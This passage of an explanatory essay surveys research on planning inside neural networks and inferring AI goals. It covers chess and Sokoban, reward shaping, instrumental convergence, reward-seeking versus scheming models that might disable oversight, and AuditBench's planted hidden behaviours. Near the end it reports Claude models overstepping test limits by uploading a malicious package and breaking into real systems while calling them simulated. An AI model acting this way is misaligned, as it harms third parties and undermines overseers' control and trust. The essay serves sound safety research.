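This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. He used 609 puzzles with two first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. He also found faint information about the seventh move, the player's fourth, which seemed to be near the limit of how far the network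 looks ahead.

Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The most important attention head responded to particular arrangements of squares, and more strongly when checkmate was near. But it responded to the same arrangements early or late in a line of moves, which suggests a fairly general method. All these puzzles were chosen because they seemed likely to require look-ahead, so the network may play many ordinary moves without looking ahead.

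Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, and the third move still affected the probability of the right answer. But 87 per cent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers changed the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

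Someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that the network had not looked ahead in these positions. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because the search that supplies the network's training targets would have put about 93 per cent of its weight on the right moves. Presumably, preferring safety is a good rule in most games, and the network also applies it in positions where it is wrong.

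### A plan that can be edited

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks to play it by *model-free reinforcement learning*, which rewards success without giving the network a model of the game or a planning procedure. The networks still behaved as though they planned. For example, they solved more levels when they had extra time to compute before moving.

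Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this as-if claim also described the agent's internal computation. They counted an agent as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

The network has a grid of activations that matches the board. For each square, the researchers trained probes to read whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Together, the probes' outputs formed connected routes between boxes and targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five turns, its plans predicted its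 later moves more accurately.

They then edited the plans. In levels designed with a short and a long route, they added activations that meant "never step here" along the short route, and others that pointed the agent towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random activations. A similar change made it push a box the long way round 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent with random activations. In the first layer, the box intervention worked only 56.2 per cent of the time.

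The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, because it came mainly from examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could evaluate them. In their Sokoban network, certain groups of activations store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The connections between these groups encode how each push changes the box's position, and they extend a route one step at a time. At an obstacle, the network produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. This supports a mechanism claim, although Taufeeque and colleagues have reverse-engineered only part of the network.

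The design of these networks suits planning well. The network Bush and colleagues studied runs three rounds of computation for every move, and each round passes information between neighbouring squares, just as a route extends square by square. Repeated rounds may not be essential, since they also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that lacks them. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

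### Rhymes and articles

Language models choose one token at a time, but some choices depend on what comes later. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model represented the word "rabbit" before the end of the second line. When the researchers changed that representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

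Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. Without these requirements, a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would seem to plan, because a probe could easily predict its future output.

The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, usually got "an" right. Switching off its features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening the same kind of features in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights corrected many of their mistakes. When writing couplets, the models often identified a suitable rhyme early but seldom planned the rest of the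 line around it.

Information that a probe can read from a model's activations may not affect the model's output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line in models from three families, and more easily in larger models. But changing those activations affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others continued to rely on the rhyming word in the first line, which was still in their context. In contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The papers may disagree partly because the two teams defined planning differently and looked for it in different parts of the text.

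### Writing the plan down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes how much they must do in one pass. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the difference with a puzzle about routes. Suppose two roads leave a town, one through places 4, 9 and 2 and the other through 7, 1 and 5, and the model must name the first place on the way to 5. Both roads look the same from the town, so the model has to work backwards from 5 to 1 to 7.

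Models that had to answer immediately could not trace long routes. A small transformer trained from scratch managed three steps, GPT-4o managed five after further training, and GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, managed seven after seeing a few examples. To manage a length, a model only had to do detectably better than guessing. Models trained to write down each step back from the destination solved routes of 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

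The limit seems to come largely from what models can learn during training. Models trained only on six-step routes never did better than guessing, but some trained on five-step routes could handle routes of up to eight steps. Earlier research also found that small transformers could learn routes of at least 15 steps if their training included easy routes as well as hard ones. Someone who knew only the network's design would therefore have overestimated what it learned.

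When a model writes "1" after "5", it can read the result back on its next pass, so each pass has to find only one link. Because written steps carry intermediate results through the output, the model doesn't have to hold them all in the activations of one pass (*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, 2026). The activations may never contain the whole plan. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations generally revealed little about the reasoning still to come, except in tasks where that reasoning followed a regular pattern.

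This matters for people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. If a model has to write down complex plans, a monitor has a chance to see them. Xu and colleagues regard their results as some support for this approach. But they tested only one kind of planning, and a model trained in easier stages might do more of it without writing it down.

### Where the planning has to happen

"A strong player must plan" can mean that its policy has to carry information about which moves lead to good results. That claim is safe, but a large enough lookup table could satisfy it. It can also mean that the player must generate and compare future lines each time it chooses a move. These experiments show that training can produce something close to search in Sokoban, and look-ahead with some comparison of lines in chess, but they don't show that every strong player needs to work this way. The network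 trained by Ruoss and colleagues can't settle the matter until somebody examines its internals. Jenner and colleagues think it may have learned to look ahead too, since its design and strength are similar to Leela's.

Garrabrant's wider claim fits the chess networks best. One was trained on positions that Stockfish had searched, and the other learned to match the results of Leela's search. Language models can do some of their planning in the text they generate. So the evidence supports the view that strong play depends on working out consequences somewhere, whether in a teacher, an outside program, written notes or the network itself.

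This view also gives a reason to expect internal planning in some systems more than others. The Sokoban agents, the clearest case of planning inside a network, had no teacher that searched, no search program around them and nowhere to write notes, and they had to solve unseen levels. Researchers could test this explanation by training Sokoban networks of the same size with and without a searching teacher, matching them for skill, and comparing how much their moves depend on an internal plan.

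## Inferring the goals of advanced models

The researchers who read plans inside Sokoban agents already knew that the agents were trying to get the boxes onto the targets. A trained system's goal is harder to infer when its success in training is consistent with more than one goal.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level, dodges obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

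In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what earned it rewards. This is an as-if claim, because their formal definition requires only that the agent's behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an arbitrary rule.

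Even "go right" is only one description of what the agent learned. It might have been heading for a tall wall, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour the first description. The part of the agent that chose its moves and the part that estimated future rewards had also learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent had no single internal goal.

When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin by continuing to train on the changed levels without rewards there. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before their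 agent stopped relying on its location. In all these cases, the experimenters knew which two goals they needed to separate.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward function from optimal behaviour. They pointed out that many reward functions always fit the behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, for example, any behaviour is optimal.

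Less trivial alternatives come from *reward shaping*. Let R be the reward for moving from state s to state s′, and let γ be the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Assign any number Φ to each state. The new reward

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policies as the old one. Suppose a robot can go from the hall straight to its charger, or through the kitchen. Reaching the charger earns 10 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. If Φ is 20 for the kitchen and zero elsewhere, the rewards are:

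| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to charger | 10 | 10 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 18 |
| Kitchen to charger | 10 | −10 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −20 |

A perfect planner behaves the same way under both rewards, although the second column seems to describe a robot that wants to be in the kitchen and avoid charging. Under R′, going through the kitchen is worth 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as under R, and going straight to the charger is still worth 10. Walking in and out of the kitchen earns 18 and then loses 18, so the two rewards would still produce the same behavior if somebody rearranged the doors. A robot that looks only one step ahead heads for the charger under R and the kitchen under R′.

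Observing an agent in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh considered rewards that depend on states, not on moves between them. If we could watch an agent behave optimally under every possible set of rules for moving between states, we could recover its reward function up to a change of scale, which doesn't affect its preferences. Moving the coin applies the same idea on a small scale.

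### Goals and mistakes

Real agents aren't optimal, so anyone who infers a goal from behaviour must also decide which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. Suppose a chess champion wins most of her games but occasionally blunders. At least four pairs fit:

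- She wants to win and sometimes makes mistakes.
- She wants to lose, but is so bad at it that she usually picks moves that help her win.
- She doesn't care about the result and makes these moves out of habit.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, blunders included, and does so perfectly.

Most people would choose the first pair, but it is not the simplest by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any pair generates the policy with very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two pairs come close to that minimum because they add almost nothing to a description of her moves. The first takes more information because it also has to specify which moves are mistakes. The second is about as simple as the first because it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner.

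Their argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible answer is the shortest. But they make a good case that it won't be the shortest in ordinary languages. Watching the champion play other games may not help either, because an observer who doesn't know how rational she is can explain her behaviour there in the same four ways.

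All four descriptions predict the same moves, but the choice between them matters if the planner improves. With good coaching, the first champion would win more often and the second would start losing on purpose. AI developers constantly make their systems better at planning, so they need to know which parts of a system's behaviour are mistakes that better planning will remove.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to assume something about goals or rationality that behaviour alone can't establish. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. With a trained network, we can also use its training history and internal activations, which Armstrong and Mindermann's argument does not cover.

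### When the goal is known

Behaviour in a new environment also depends on what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its next decision, even if the agent chooses optimally given its beliefs and correctly predicts what its actions do in the training environment.

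Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything observed in training. In one, A would work for 20 per cent of these new patients and B for 80 per cent. In the other, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned, and therefore which treatment it will choose.

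This happens because only 40 per cent of the original patients had healthy blood pressure. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond once a drug had changed their blood pressure. Treatment B worked for everyone in the healthy group, so its new success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. Treatment A worked for half of that group, so its new rate could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. In a case like this, an observer can use the theorem to rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than the other's worst. If 90 per cent of the original patients had been in the healthy group, with the same success rates, B would have worked for at least 90 per cent and A for at most 55, so the observer could have ruled out A.

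Richens had earlier helped show how to recover a world model from an agent's choices, but that result covers the world as it is, not after a change such as the introduction of a second drug. Bellot and colleagues use causal models only to represent the agent's decisions, and make no claim about its internal structure.

### What coherence requires

Some researchers argue that competence narrows the range of possible goals. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. Starting with an apple, she swaps it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and has lost three pence. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences are not circular like this, and meet three other conditions, behaves as though it gave each outcome a numerical utility and always chose the gamble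 with the highest average utility. A very capable system should not waste resources as the trader does, so on this argument, we should expect it to have a utility function.

As with the coherence theorems that Wentworth discussed, the conclusion is only an as-if claim. It also says little about behaviour unless we limit what the utility function can depend on. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) note in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that any agent maximises a function that gives 1 to the actions it takes and 0 to all others. The trader may simply enjoy trading, so to call her incoherent we must make an assumption about her goals, namely that she cares only about the fruit and money she ends up with.

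Von Neumann and Morgenstern also require that the agent can rank any two options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent without a complete ranking can still avoid certain losses if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Training also penalises only the inconsistencies that reduce a system's reward, and many may never come up. In any case, "get the coin" and "go right" are both coherent goals, so we can't use coherence to determine which one the CoinRun agent has.

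### Keeping options open

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this idea, which is called *instrumental convergence*. Suppose a robot can turn left into a room where it must stay, or right into a hall that leads to three other rooms. If we choose the value of each room at random from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal three times out of four. If turning left instead means being switched off, and turning right leads to 99 rooms, staying on is optimal for 99 per cent of reward functions chosen this way.

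The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and gives enough weight to the distant future. The environment must also have the right symmetry, so that every outcome on the smaller side has a counterpart on the larger one, and the method of choosing reward functions must not favour either side. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that agents needn't be optimal, provided that changing their goals would redirect them towards different outcomes. That result still concerns most possible settings, rather than those that training is likely to produce.

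This last point is the most serious objection. The 99 per cent is a share of reward functions, and it would be a probability only if training picked goals at random. The CoinRun agents' goals were not random, since agents with several different starting weights learned to go right. Trained models are also not optimal. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models finish training without discovering certain ways to cheat that would have earned them more reward.

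Training can also produce behavior that looks like instrumental convergence but has a different cause. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. An optimal agent with the goal of opening chests would have skipped the spare keys, but this agent had learned to value keys themselves because they were scarce in training.

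Instrumental convergence still supports a conditional prediction. If a capable model has a long-term goal about the state of the world, we should expect it to seek resources and avoid being switched off. We need separate evidence that it has such a goal.

### Which motives does training select?

Mallen and Shlegeris consider a model that learns to write code by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on how many tests its code passes and on a score from a second model. They describe three kinds of motive that could all earn the maximum reward:

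- A *reward-seeker* wants the reward itself, or something close to it.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long term, and earns rewards so that developers will deploy it and give it more influence.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the second model, that together produce the same behaviour.

They use "motive" only to predict behaviour, without claiming that any separate part of the network corresponds to it. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* has a similar list, including scoring highly on the training metric, proxies for that metric, and generally useful goals such as power and knowledge.

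*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, explains that all three motives lead to the same behaviour in training but can lead to different behaviour after deployment. A schemer might disable oversight, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue strategies unlike any in its training. The motive that the developers intended may earn less reward than any of these if the reward is flawed, for example if a model can score higher by ignoring its instructions.

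Mallen and Shlegeris use considerations other than performance to choose among the motives, but these considerations conflict. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward, which favours schemers, although one commenter objected that counting goals is meaningless without knowing which ones a neural network tends to learn. Reward-seekers are faster than schemers because they can skip the reasoning about why reward is useful. Narrow habits are faster still, but they don't help in situations that training didn't cover. According to the follow-up, the account omits the effects of a model's own reflection, which may matter most.

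Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give much more weight to the training that comes before reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to predict text, which involves imitating many characters. In their view, later training mostly refines one of these, the helpful assistant. When a model learns to give a certain answer, it becomes more like the sort of character who would give it.

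Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code without telling the user. These models also began to express a wish to harm people. But when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, models trained on the same code did not become malicious, presumably because a decent assistant might well write it on request. A theory based only on which code earns a reward would not predict this difference. However, Marks and colleagues were explaining results that others had already published, and they are unsure how complete their account is.

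### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for reward-seeking that is equivalent to moving the coin. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader prefers Python code written with list comprehensions, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Both copies were given the same programming tasks. If the first used comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the *grader gap* would be 50 points, meaning that the model's choices followed the grader's preference over the developer's.

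They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gaps stayed near zero. In another test, a model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and then found that it needed the tool. The late version's decision to keep its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

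Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Other researchers had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. When Højmark's team trained models to flatter either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the method identified the right target on short programming tasks.

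This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader influence what the late versions do. It can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so it doesn't separate reward-seekers from schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest offering a model a high reward for doing something plainly harmful. A pure reward-seeker should accept, but both a schemer that wants to be deployed and a model with good values should refuse.

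### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can test methods of finding hidden motives by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking an investigator to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. All then had further training to stop them from disclosing it.

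The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without access to the model's activations. The tool removed the usual chat format, so that the model continued a piece of text, and used another AI to generate varied texts for it to continue. Without another AI to generate these texts, the technique did no better than conversation.

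Access to the activations helped less. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40 to 47 per cent on those that had learned from documents and hardly changed on those that had learned from demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model, and adding a vector meant to make the models more honest reduced overall success to 22 per cent.

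The activations may still have contained useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced good clues that the investigator ignored, couldn't distinguish from noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. A better investigator might have done more with them. Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents, and much less often on the others. Motives that arise during ordinary training could be harder to find than behaviours planted in either way, and an investigator that misses 42 per cent of planted behaviours can't show that a model has no hidden motives.

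### Four break-ins and their motives

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to retrieve a secret from a fictional company and were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that claim in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

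In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It might have been honestly mistaken, it might not have cared whether the targets were real, or it might have talked itself into believing they weren't, so that it could continue.

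Anthropic tested the first possibility by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies attributed 79 per cent of it to real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1 per cent of the time during the incident. The model was therefore able to recognise the evidence but misread it in context, which makes an ordinary mistake less likely.

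The researchers then edited the record of the incident just before the model committed to uploading the package, and reran it from there. When they added signs that the network was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A model completely indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to change its behaviour.

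Momentum also seems to have contributed. When the researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of runs, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Evidence from the activations was weaker. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model called the environment simulated, output from a tool that translates activations into words suggested it was real, but such tools can produce details that aren't in the activations.

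Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar, apparently for a different reason. It attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's, and its reasoning described the website as real. Adding further evidence that the company was real, a record showing it was years old, made almost no difference to how often the model accessed the site. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate from 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining access was harmless reading. A clear prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have assumed that it had permission.

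Anthropic blames the incidents on biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. Its evidence included the training history of Mythos 5. A version trained on more tasks designed to teach it to respect limits scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have more experience with them. This is surprising because the mistake in July came from believing what the models wrote. The edited records are better evidence because they don't depend on a model's account of itself, though they start from a point where the model has already begun to misbehave.

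Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because biased reasoning is a fault in the planner and recklessness is closer to a fault in the goal. A more capable model might reason better but be just as reckless. One could try to separate the two faults by telling the model that its target has a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of being real and seeing when it stops, much as Nayebi uses lotteries to measure an agent's beliefs. If the model accepted the stated odds, it would not have to judge the evidence itself. A model whose only fault was biased reasoning should then stop even when the odds are low, while a reckless one would stop only when the target was almost certain to be real.
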